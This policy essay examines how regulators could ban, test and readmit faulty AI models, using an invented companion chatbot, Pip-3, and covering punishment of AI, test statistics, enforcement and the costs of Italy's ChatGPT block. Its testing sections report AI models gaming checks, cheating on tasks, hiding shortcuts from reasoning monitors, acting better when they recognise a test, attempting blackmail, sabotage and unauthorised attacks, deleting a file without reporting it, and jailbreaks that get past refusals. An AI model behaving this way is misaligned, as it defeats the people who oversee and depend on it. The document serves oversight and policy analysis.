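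Proof-based terms encourage developers to report faults they can already fix, since a company with a tested repair might lose the model for only a few days. But developers have the strongest reason to keep quiet about faults they don't know how to fix, because reporting one could mean losing the model for good. Those are the faults officials most need to hear about. The regulator could reduce that risk by letting a developer that reports promptly keep the model running for its safest uses, such as Pip-3's hotel assistant, while it looks for a repair.

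The Rite Aid order combines the two approaches by imposing a five-year ban followed by conditions. Developers replace most AI models within five years, so a ban that long would effectively be permanent. It is better to keep a faulty model offline only until it is proven safe, and to fine the developer for any concealment. A fine punishes the developer without keeping the homework tutor and the hotel assistant that use the model offline after it is safe.

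### Can a model be punished or rehabilitated?

Some legal scholars would sentence the AI itself. The best known is the Israeli law professor Gabriel Hallevy, who started from the fact that courts convict companies, which have no feelings or bodies. In an interview reproduced in Afflictor's *I Don’t Think That Imprisonment For Robots Would Be Effective*, he says that any human punishment can apply to a robot after some "fine-tuning adjustments". His method is to ask what a punishment means for a person and find an equivalent for the AI. The table compares the sentences he proposed in a 2010 article with the closest measures against a product.

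| Human sentence | Hallevy's equivalent for an AI | Closest measure against a product |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Deleting the software | Ordered deletion |
| Prison | Putting it out of use for a set period | Fixed-term suspension |
| Suspended sentence | A recorded sentence, carried out if it offends again | Probation |
| Community service | Work for the public | None |
| Fine | Payment from its own money, or work if it has none | Fine on the developer |

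Giannini's *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* describes Hallevy's argument that an AI can be guilty. A crime usually needs an act and a state of mind. Hallevy counts any outward action as an act, and considers a machine aware if it uses the information it takes in to form a picture of its surroundings. In Hallevy's view, the machine has intent if it predicts that a result is very likely and acts anyway, so a chess program would count as intending to win.

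Hallevy (2015) is more cautious in *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems*. He allows that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on machines yet, but thinks this "odd consequence" will follow unless lawmakers change the basic definitions of criminal law. His argument is about what those definitions permit and does not establish that sentencing a machine would achieve anything.

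Hot Air's *When robots break the law* (2015) reports that Hallevy considers rehabilitation and incapacitation (making an offender unable to offend) applicable to AI, while lashing a robot would be meaningless. Switching Pip-3 off incapacitates it, and retraining might rehabilitate it. Both aims support a ban that ends once the model is shown to be safe to return. A fixed term would also serve retribution and deterrence, but those make sense only for the developer.

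In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch take the idea of punishing AI seriously because of "Hard AI Crimes", in which a machine does something criminal but no identifiable person is to blame. They describe Random Darknet Shopper, an art project that spent $100 in bitcoin each week on an online market and bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, then returned everything except the drugs. Its makers were easy to find, but strangers around the world could jointly write a similar program without any of them foreseeing what it would buy.

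Abbott and Sarch think that punishing an AI in such a case could express society's condemnation and deter others, but they list several costs:

- **Conceptual confusion:** criminal law would apply ideas such as guilt to things they may not fit.
- **Expressive costs:** a conviction could send the wrong message about what the machine is.
- **Spillover:** the punishment would also hurt innocent people, such as those who depend on the AI.
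- **Rights creep:** treating an AI as an offender could lead to demands for legal rights.

They therefore prefer to change the law that applies to people, which they think would bring much the same benefits. This is convincing for a commercial chatbot, because a known company trained it, sells it and can repair it. The argument is less complete for an autonomous program with no owner, since there may be nobody to sue. But a conviction would have little effect on such a program, and officials would still have to find and switch off the machines it runs on.

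Lemley and Casey, whose work on court orders against robots informed the Pip case, compare punishing a robot to kicking a puppy that can't understand why it is being hurt. They accept that punishment may comfort victims, but doubt that this justifies it. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) found that people wanted to punish AI systems and robots, yet doubted that doing so would deter or reform them, or satisfy the need for retribution.

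Lemley and Casey are more hopeful about changing a robot's behaviour, though they warn that making a system "unlearn" something can be difficult or even impossible. For a system that has kept learning after its release, they suggest returning to a version from before the trouble began and developing it differently. That works only if an earlier version was sound, so going back a month would not help if Pip-3 acquired its fault in its original training.

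The answer would change if the law treated an AI as a person. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* lists loss of liberty, deletion and permanent alteration among the possible punishments for an AI person convicted of a serious crime. Retraining, an ordinary repair for a product, would then require a trial.

Developers could try to make punishment work by building models that care about their own money or freedom. *Governing AI Agents* warns that an agent that valued its money might come into conflict with the people it works for, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off.

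## What would a developer have to prove before a banned model returned?

If a ban ends when the developer proves the model is fixed, the regulator needs to define what counts as proof. Suppose the developer of Pip-3, the invented companion model, announces that it has fixed the model. That could mean only that Pip-3 no longer encourages self-harm in conversations like those the regulator tried. It could mean that the developer has removed the cause of the fault, so that Pip-3 won't start encouraging users to starve themselves instead. Or it could mean that Pip-3 is acceptably safe overall, at least for the uses the company sells it for.

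| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reported fault is gone | Repeats of the original tests, and new tests of the same kind | The fault appears in situations the testers left out |
| Its cause is gone | Tests in very different situations, tests with the filters off, an audit of the training records | Nobody identified the real cause |
| The model is acceptably safe overall | A safety case, independent red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), a monitored limited release | A danger nobody thought to look for |

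Developers of blocked models have so far proved at most the narrowest claim, that a reported problem is fixed. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5, for example, dealt with one reported jailbreak. It is harder to prove that the cause is gone, because developers often don't know what it is, and impossible to prove that a model is completely safe.

A workable law would require strict proof that the developer had fixed the reported fault. The developer would have to provide enough evidence about the cause to rule out a cosmetic repair, but would have to prove overall safety only for stated uses.

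### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose testers hold *n* conversations with Pip and it fails in none of them. If Pip's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing each conversation is 1 − *p*, and its chance of passing all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95 per cent confidence, the testers can rule out any failure rate that would have given Pip less than a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 shows that the highest rate they can't rule out is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

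Passing 3,000 tests without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. If people use the model ten million times a day, there could still be up to 10,000 failures daily. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 tests cannot show it. To bring the upper limit down to ten failures a day, the developer would need three million tests without a failure.

The regulator in the Pip case wanted a rate below one in 10,000, which takes 30,000 clean tests. But demanding a perfect score also keeps out good models. Suppose Pip-3 really fails once in 20,000 conversations, half the permitted rate. It would still have only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 tests without a failure. A longer test that permits a few failures gives the same assurance and treats a good model more fairly:

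| Failures permitted | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a model at half that rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,500 | 31% |
| 3 | 78,000 | 45% |
| 10 | 170,000 | 76% |

Testers can run 170,000 conversations cheaply by having another model play the user. Grading them is harder, because a program has to do most of that too, and it will miss some failures. If the grader catches only half of the failures, 30,000 tests with none detected show only that the failure rate is below one in 5,000, which is not good enough for Pip.

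The tests also have to be independent of one another. If testers write 100 conversations and reword each one 30 times, the resulting 3,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 100 would. Passing all of them would then show only that the failure rate is below 3 per cent.

A developer can also resubmit a model until it passes by luck. A model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing each time, and so about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. The regulator should limit the number of attempts, or at least raise the standard each time.

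### Why real use differs from the tests

The figure of 10,000 failures a day depends on real conversations resembling the test conversations. If every test involves a distressed user and only one real conversation in a hundred does, the figure falls to 100. But the failure rate can also be higher in real use than in the tests, for several reasons.

Developers may not test for the fault. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter users, agree with their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company started restoring the previous version three days later. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial had liked it. A few expert testers felt the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery,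 so it released the update based on the test and trial results. The trial was a poor check on this fault, since people tend to enjoy being agreed with.

Before readmitting a banned model, a regulator should test for more than the fault that led to the ban, because retraining can introduce new faults, as the GPT-4o update did. Experts who have talked to the model at length should also be able to delay its return if they have concerns, even when it scores well on the tests. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would let such concerns block a launch.

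Some users try to make the model fail. In November 2026 the security startup Gray Swan ran a public competition in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 2.8 per cent of the attempts succeeded, and that the most resistant model failed in 0.3 per cent. Even 0.3 per cent is not very reassuring, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, 231 of them at that rate would give an even chance of success. In practice skill matters a great deal, and only 1,179 of the participants ever succeeded. A red-teaming report should therefore give the number of attackers, their skill, how long they had and how often they succeeded. Even long red-teaming can miss a jailbreak, as it missed the one Amazon found in Fable 5.

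Testing Pip-3 only as Pip, in conversation, would miss problems that appear when it has another name or uses tools. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes fictional dilemmas in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage someone's research. It did so significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. This is a concern for Pip-3 because other firms rent it and run it under other names, as with the homework tutor and the hotel assistant. The researchers also found that safety training based on ordinary chats had not prepared Claude for tasks in which it used tools.

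Models can also influence one another, so a model that passes tests alone could behave differently in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat. If a reviewer had accepted the teammate's work, 94 per cent cheated, and 34 per cent still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected it.

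### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better because it detects that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

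Recognising a test changes how a model behaves. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to stop taking covert actions against its instructions. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that this recognition reduced misbehaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use, and it is hard to say how much.

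Developers now treat this as a routine problem. The assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Kutasov and colleagues experimented on older Claude models partly because Anthropic had trained those models before it published the test scenarios, so the scenarios could not have been in their training data.

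The regulator can make its tests harder for the model to recognise by keeping them private and basing them on real conversations, with the users' consent. After a limited release, it can also compare the model's failure rate in tests with its rate in similar live conversations. If Pip fails once in 20,000 tests but once in 2,000 similar real conversations, the tests understate its failure rate, whether or not Pip recognised them.

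### Does retraining remove the cause?

Retraining often reduces the fault that a developer trained against, but the improvement may not extend much further. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 on three kinds of dilemma, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15 per cent.

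Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons worked much better, cutting the rate to about 3 per cent, and a larger set cut it to about 1 per cent. A regulator going by those numbers would probably have let the model return. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits that covered other situations. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

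The researchers got better results by training Claude on a different problem, advising users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. This matched the best result on the test with one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better on the wider audit. One company ran these experiments on its own older models, so the exact figures may not apply to others.

The regulator should therefore require the developer to disclose what it trained the model on, and should keep a second set of tests that look nothing like the first. For Pip, the second set might include a worried parent asking what to say to a child, or a user who mentions self-harm in passing while planning a holiday. Kutasov and colleagues do think direct training is sensible for a narrow fault, such as susceptibility to one known jailbreak. In that case, the developer could reasonably claim to have fixed the fault without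 addressing its cause.

Testers have to examine the repaired model itself, because a repair method approved in advance might not work on it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical training in good behaviour could still end up with different values. The difference came from documents used earlier in their training. A procedure that repaired a competitor's chatbot might therefore not repair Pip-3.

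Retraining can even hide a fault. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small Google training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Terms that models use to discuss shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the answers rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

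Anyone who counted only the shortcuts the model admitted to would have concluded that it was improving. Google uses this example to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A regulator should also avoid making a low count of admissions a condition of return, because the developer could meet it by training the model to stop admitting shortcuts.

Some developers try to remove a dangerous ability by leaving out the training material that teaches it. The Chinese company Moonshot left cyberattack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent. That doubled the share of tasks it failed, but the previous Kimi model had scored only 33 per cent. Presumably a model that is good at programming can work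 out much of what was left out. A regulator that checked only whether Moonshot had removed the data would have approved a model far better at hacking than the one before it.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common. If the method works on large commercial models, a developer could show that a particular reward had caused Pip to agree with everything its users said, and that the new training no longer had this effect. The method appeared only in December 2026, so it is too early to write it into law.

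Testers can already run a cruder check by switching off a model's classifiers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this with GPT-6 Astra before its release, turning off the classifiers that block cyberattacks to see what the model would attempt on its own. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that in simulated exercises the model attempted unauthorised attacks, and did so more often than two earlier OpenAI models. If Pip fails as often as before once its new classifier is off, the company has blocked the bad behaviour without fixing its cause. That may be acceptable, but the regulator ought to know it. AISI's result is also a warning that a successor can be worse than the model it replaces.

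### Arguing the whole case

The developer brings this evidence together in its safety case. Stelling and colleagues list the usual arguments in safety cases for advanced AI. The developer can argue that the model is unable to do the harm, that safeguards will prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it.

An inability argument won't work for Pip, because any chatbot that can hold a conversation can write a cruel sentence. The company has to rely on the classifier and the retraining. Suppose the retrained model gives a dangerous reply in one conversation in 1,000, and the classifier misses one dangerous reply in 20. Multiplying the two rates gives one failure in 20,000 conversations, which is well within the limit. But the dangerous replies that remain after retraining may be subtle ones that the classifier is also bad at spotting. If it misses half of those, the rate is one in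 2,000 and Pip fails. The testers should measure the two safeguards together as well as separately, and a reviewer should be suspicious of any safety case that calculates the combined failure rate by multiplying the separate ones.

The safety case also has to state how much risk is acceptable. A developer could set this level by comparing the model with competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues note that several developers already do this, and that it could lower standards across the industry. A fixed numerical limit avoids this problem. Stelling and colleagues also recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety and deciding in advance what protection each level of risk requires, so that the developer cannot choose the protection after seeing the results.

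A company writing its own safety case will naturally choose the evidence that helps it. Anthropic (2025) tried one way to address this in its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which assessed the risk of catastrophe from harmful actions by Claude Opus 4 itself. An internal team whose job is to challenge the company's safety work and the outside evaluator METR both reviewed the report, and Anthropic published their reviews with some passages redacted. A regulator could go further and pay someone to write the strongest case against letting the model return.

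Such reviews can take weeks. Anthropic finished the report on 26 October 2025, nearly ten weeks after it stopped collecting evidence on 20 August. In a six-month suspension, a review of that length would leave Pip's developer less than four months for the repair. The model must also stay unchanged during the review.

### Could a published score decide?

It would be simpler to ban any model that scores badly on a standard test and readmit it once it scores well. Gray Swan's tracker, launched at the beginning of December 2026, offers something close to such a test. It measures how often an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, and the differences are very large:

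| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A threshold based on these rates would have advantages over the US government's June letter to Anthropic, because every developer would know the limit in advance and an outsider would measure the rates. Gray Swan also keeps the test items private so they stay out of training data.

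Cheating is a plausible thing to measure. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) suggests that a model that cheats when little is at stake may do worse when more is. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) cites some evidence for this from Anthropic research in August, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Cheating can also make the other exit tests unreliable. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that it is already a problem for people who evaluate agents, and that more capable models may find new ways to do it.

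A limit on the cheating rate would be hard to choose. A limit of 50 per cent would ban the bottom two models, whose scores could not be put down to bad luck. A limit of 5 per cent would ban Gemini 4 Neon and spare Claude Fable 5.2, but the test may be too small to support that distinction. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. With one variant per scenario, a score of 0.8 per cent would mean one cheat in 125 runs, and the true rate could be as high as 3.7 per cent. Gray Swan's other scores imply that it ran more than 125, but 25 scenarios are still a small sample of the work people give to agents.

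The score also counts every cheat equally. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it. Most people would consider that worse than an agent tampering with its own test results, but a model could halve its score by giving up only the harmless kind of cheating. Once permission to sell a product depends on the score, developers will also train their models to improve it, and the Anthropic experiments suggest that the score would then be less informative about behaviour elsewhere.

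A high cheating rate would be a good reason to open an investigation, and a low one would be a good condition of return, but the rate alone should not settle either decision. The limit for returning should be stricter than the limit that triggers a ban. If both were 20 per cent, a model whose true cheating rate is about 20 per cent could be banned and readmitted every few months by chance. If the limit were 20 per cent for a ban and 5 per cent for return, the developer would have to make a real improvement.

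### Terms for the first year back

Since no exit test can settle the matter, the probation has to go on collecting evidence. Pip-3's terms might look like this:

- Access widens in stages, much as Lotronex and Tysabri first returned for selected patients. The hotel assistant comes back first, because nobody found a fault in it. Then 20,000 adults may use Pip for a month, followed by all adults if the results hold. Children have to wait for the final decision.
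- The company logs every change to the weights, the standing instructions and the classifier. It keeps the conversations that its filters flag, and a random sample of the rest from users who have agreed to this.
- The company reports a serious incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if somebody is in immediate danger. These are the deadlines in New York's RAISE Act. It also runs a channel for outsiders to report faults, as Anthropic did when it invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5.
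- The regulator chooses the outside testers, and the company pays for them. They write new tests each quarter, try Pip-3 under its other names and with tools, and run part of the tests with the classifier off.
- The probation ends after four quarters of normal use. A quarter in which the company barely offers Pip does not count. After the fourth, the conditions lapse unless the regulator gives written reasons for extending them.

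Before Pip returns, the developer has to show that its failure rate is below one in 10,000. The rule for suspending Pip again also needs a numerical threshold, but the burden of proof should move to the regulator, which should have to show that the rate is probably above one in 10,000. Otherwise, chance failures would keep shutting the service down.

Suppose the testers hold 100,000 new conversations each quarter. A model exactly at the limit would fail in about ten of them, and the regulator could suspend Pip if it fails in 16 or more.

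| Pip's true failure rate | Chance of suspension in one quarter |
|---|---|
| Half the limit | Less than 0.01% |
| At the limit | 5% |
| Twice the limit | 84% |
| Three times the limit | Over 99% |

If there were 11 to 15 failures, the testers would run another 100,000 conversations before anyone decided. The regulator should suspend Pip-3 at once and investigate afterwards, without waiting for the quarterly count, if a user dies after Pip has encouraged self-harm, or if the company has hidden an incident or changed the model without reporting it.

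## Can a ban on one model be enforced, and what does it cost?

The conditions for Pip-3's return matter only if the ban works. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can switch it off. A ban is harder to enforce if the developer can release a near-copy under another name, or if outsiders already have the weights.

### Which models does the order cover?

A developer can get round a ban on a named model without violating the ban's wording. The crudest way is to rename the model. The developer can also fine-tune it, training it a little further on new examples so that its weights change slightly, or distil it, training a different model to imitate its outputs. The distilled model may behave much like the original, even though the developer copied none of its weights.

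Ordinary product updates raise the same problem. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that this model, announced in October 2026, is a further-trained version of July's Kimi K3. A ban on "Kimi K3" issued in September would arguably not have covered it.

A regulator can define the banned model in four ways:

| Definition | What it catches | What it misses | Who else it affects |
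|---|---|---|---|
| By weights | Exact copies under any name | Any version with changed weights | Nobody |
| By lineage | Versions made from the banned weights | Models trained from scratch | Harmless versions, such as a hotel assistant |
| By capability or fault | Any model that fails a set test | Models that behave well only in tests | Competitors |
| By developer | Everything the company makes | Copies held by others | The company's safe models |

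A ban that defines the model by its weights is precise but easy to evade. Matching fingerprints prove that two weight files are identical, but changing a single number in a file gives it a different fingerprint.

Lineage is a better basis because the developer knows which weights it started from, and the regulator can demand its training records. The order has to specify whether it covers models distilled from Pip-3. A company whose training data happened to include a few hundred of Pip's replies has not copied Pip-3, so the order could cover distilled models only if someone deliberately trained them to imitate it.

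A ban that defines a model by its capability applies to every model with that capability. If the US government had banned every model that could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report on Fable 5, it would have had to ban at least eight other models, according to Anthropic.

The best order would combine these definitions. For Pip, it could cover Pip-3, any model made by altering its weights, and any model trained to imitate it. It could also bar the company from releasing another companion model until it passed the self-harm test. That restriction would apply to a "Pip-4" trained from scratch on the same conversations, but not to the company's translation software.

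### How easily can others copy a model's abilities?

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a set of economic scenarios, estimates that training a leading model in 2026 costs roughly $1.5 billion. Matching the previous generation by distilling and further training an open-weight model costs tens of millions of dollars, falling to about $5 million by 2030 in the scenarios. These are projections, but many companies can already afford tens of millions.

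People disagree about how much distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. In a Chinese technology column, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) argues that distillation can help a developer catch up but not take the lead. He reports that Moonshot credits Kimi K3's gains to its own design innovations. He also points out that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on K3 after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This shows that Moonshot could make progress despite those defences, but it doesn't show how much the company had gained from distillation before.

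Once a hosted model is offline, nobody can collect new outputs from it, so a ban would slow imitators who depend on distillation but not a laboratory that relies on its own research.

### What can a ban on an open-weight model still reach?

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor the model's users, improve its safeguards for everyone or withdraw it, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can also remove the safeguards. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

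A ban can still make such a model harder to get. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such removal as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. But finding every copy would be hard, because Hugging Face hosts more than 200,000 text-generating models, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), and anyone can upload a copy under a new name.

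A model's size also affects how well a ban can be enforced. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for running Kimi K3. Few people own that much equipment, so most would have to use the model through a cloud company, which a government can order to stop offering it. The smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a good home computer, and a ban would hardly affect someone who had already downloaded it.

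App stores can remove products built on a banned model, and public bodies can stop buying them. A ban is also fairly easy to enforce against businesses because their auditors, insurers and customers may ask what software they use. It would therefore be more effective at stopping a company from selling a faulty open-weight companion bot than at stopping a criminal from using an open-weight model for hacking.

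National borders limit how far a ban can be enforced. Commey observes that China's rules for AI services give its government no power to recall copies held abroad, and that American controls on chip exports cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. The best time to act is before publication. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service for eleven days before it released the weights, and during that time an order from the Chinese government could still have kept them private.

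### A ban can outlast the model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had reached version 5.2 by November. A one-year ban imposed that June on Fable 5 alone would have had little effect once customers could switch to a newer version. A ban that also covered successors could have kept versions 5.1 and 5.2 off the market until June 2027, which would have hurt the company far more. When models are replaced this quickly, whether a ban covers successors may matter more than how long it lasts.

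A ban on a hosted model also does less to keep its abilities scarce as open-weight models catch up. Recent estimates of how far they lag behind the best closed models vary:

- **General ability, 2026:** Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds an average lag of four months since January.
- **General ability, 3 December 2026:** Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long open-weight models took to match earlier scores by closed ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.
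- **Hacking, mid-2026:** AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025.
- **Public and private tests:** *How far behind are open models?*, which compares results from 17 tests, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret.

The last comparison suggests that public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because developers can prepare for the tests. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the gap at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, so open-weight models have probably been catching up faster.

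A ban also keeps a model's abilities scarce for less time if it starts later. If open-weight models are five months behind and a regulator bans a model two months after its release, the ban can keep its abilities scarce for only about three months. Rival closed models may end the scarcity sooner. The US government restricted Fable 5 three days after its release, so by AISI's estimate a ban could have kept its hacking abilities scarce for four to seven months at most. After that, a one-year ban would have protected few people from those abilities.

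General scores show a similar pattern. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that in October the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its index and Claude Fable 5.1 53. So within five months of Fable 5's release, a model whose developer had promised to publish its weights scored higher overall than Fable 5's successor.

Hacking ability may stay scarce for longer. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the big jumps that closed models made in April 2026. The policy group Aspen Digital reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest closed models. But a Lawfare article argues that open-weight models are already extremely useful for organising attacks and that it is too late to keep such abilities from people who would misuse them. Both can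 be true, because an attacker may not need the best model. A ban might therefore keep the most advanced hacking abilities scarce without limiting access to ordinary ones.

### Who has to wait?

A restriction delays only people who have no substitute. Commey uses a model to compare well-resourced attackers, such as state agencies, with the many organisations that defend their own computer systems. The attackers might steal the restricted AI model's weights, train another model on its outputs, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent. A small hospital's IT department is unlikely to do any of these.

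Commey assumes that members of each group find substitutes at a constant rate of λ per year, so the chance of having found one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). In his example, the rate is 0.95 for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year, 61 per cent of attackers would have a substitute, compared with 50 per cent of defenders. Ending the restriction then would therefore give new access to a larger share of defenders than of attackers.

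The rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Commey also warns that the result does not prove that unrestricted access is better. Unskilled attackers may have no substitute, so a restriction might hold them back for as long as it lasts. He built his model to study when developers should publish weights, but the same reasoning applies to bans. Before banning an AI model for its hacking abilities, a regulator should ask which attackers the ban would delay.

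A ban can deprive defenders of a model they need. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems, Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' recorded actions. It first tried commercial models, which refused because the material contained real attack commands. It finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines. A ban would leave a defender in much the same position as these refusals did. Hugging Face now recommends that defenders keep a vetted model of their own in reserve.

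### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's block on ChatGPT in April 2023 gave economists a rare chance to measure what people lose when a chatbot becomes unavailable. Because the block came without warning and applied to only one country, they could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere, before and after it began, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if Italian output fell by 5 per cent while French output fell by 2 per cent, they would attribute the extra 3 percentage points to the block.

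*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), an early study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50 per cent in the first two working days of the ban. It used data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The 50 per cent fall was in the chance that a programmer belonging to an organisation would publish a new software release, which was only 2.4 per cent on a typical day. The study's broader measures of output showed no significant change.

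Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which compared over 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during four working days before the block and four after it. This time they found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output. Italians resolved fewer reported problems in their software, but that result weakens after a correction for testing many outcomes at once. Less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something in the first two days of the block. One possible reason is that ChatGPT at the time made many coding mistakes that beginners failed to notice.

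*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over a longer period, from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. During the block, Italusers' output was 6.4 per cent lower and they took up new programming languages less often. When ChatGPT returned, activities such as reviewing one another's code rose by 9.6 per cent. Beginners' output depended most on ChatGPT, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found.

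Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short because software projects run through cycles of design, coding and testing. For a ban lasting months, their estimate is the better guide. It is an average across all the programmers, including those who had never used ChatGPT, so regular users probably lost more. But both studies cover only public projects on GitHub, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology.

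Many Italians also looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's relative scale, which is not a percentage of all searches. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for actual VPN use, but they found that about 9 per cent more people that week used hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location. They note that many employers forbid such tools, so the block probably had more effect at work than at home.

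*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) matched 228 Italian companies with 228 elsewhere in Europe of similar size, profitability and industry. During the block, shares in Italian companies in industries where ChatGPT could do much of the work, such as information and professional services, underperformed by about 9 per cent. Shares in smaller and younger companies also did worse than those in larger and older ones. The researchers checked whether these industries simply react more strongly to bad news about Italy, and found no similar drop when a rating agency lowered its outlook for the country in 2022.

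A loss of 9 per cent seems far too large to be explained by four weeks without a chatbot that was only four months old. The shares also did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had lost confidence in these companies' long-term prospects because of uncertainty about privacy rules. If so, the loss mostly reflects fear of future restrictions. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant change.

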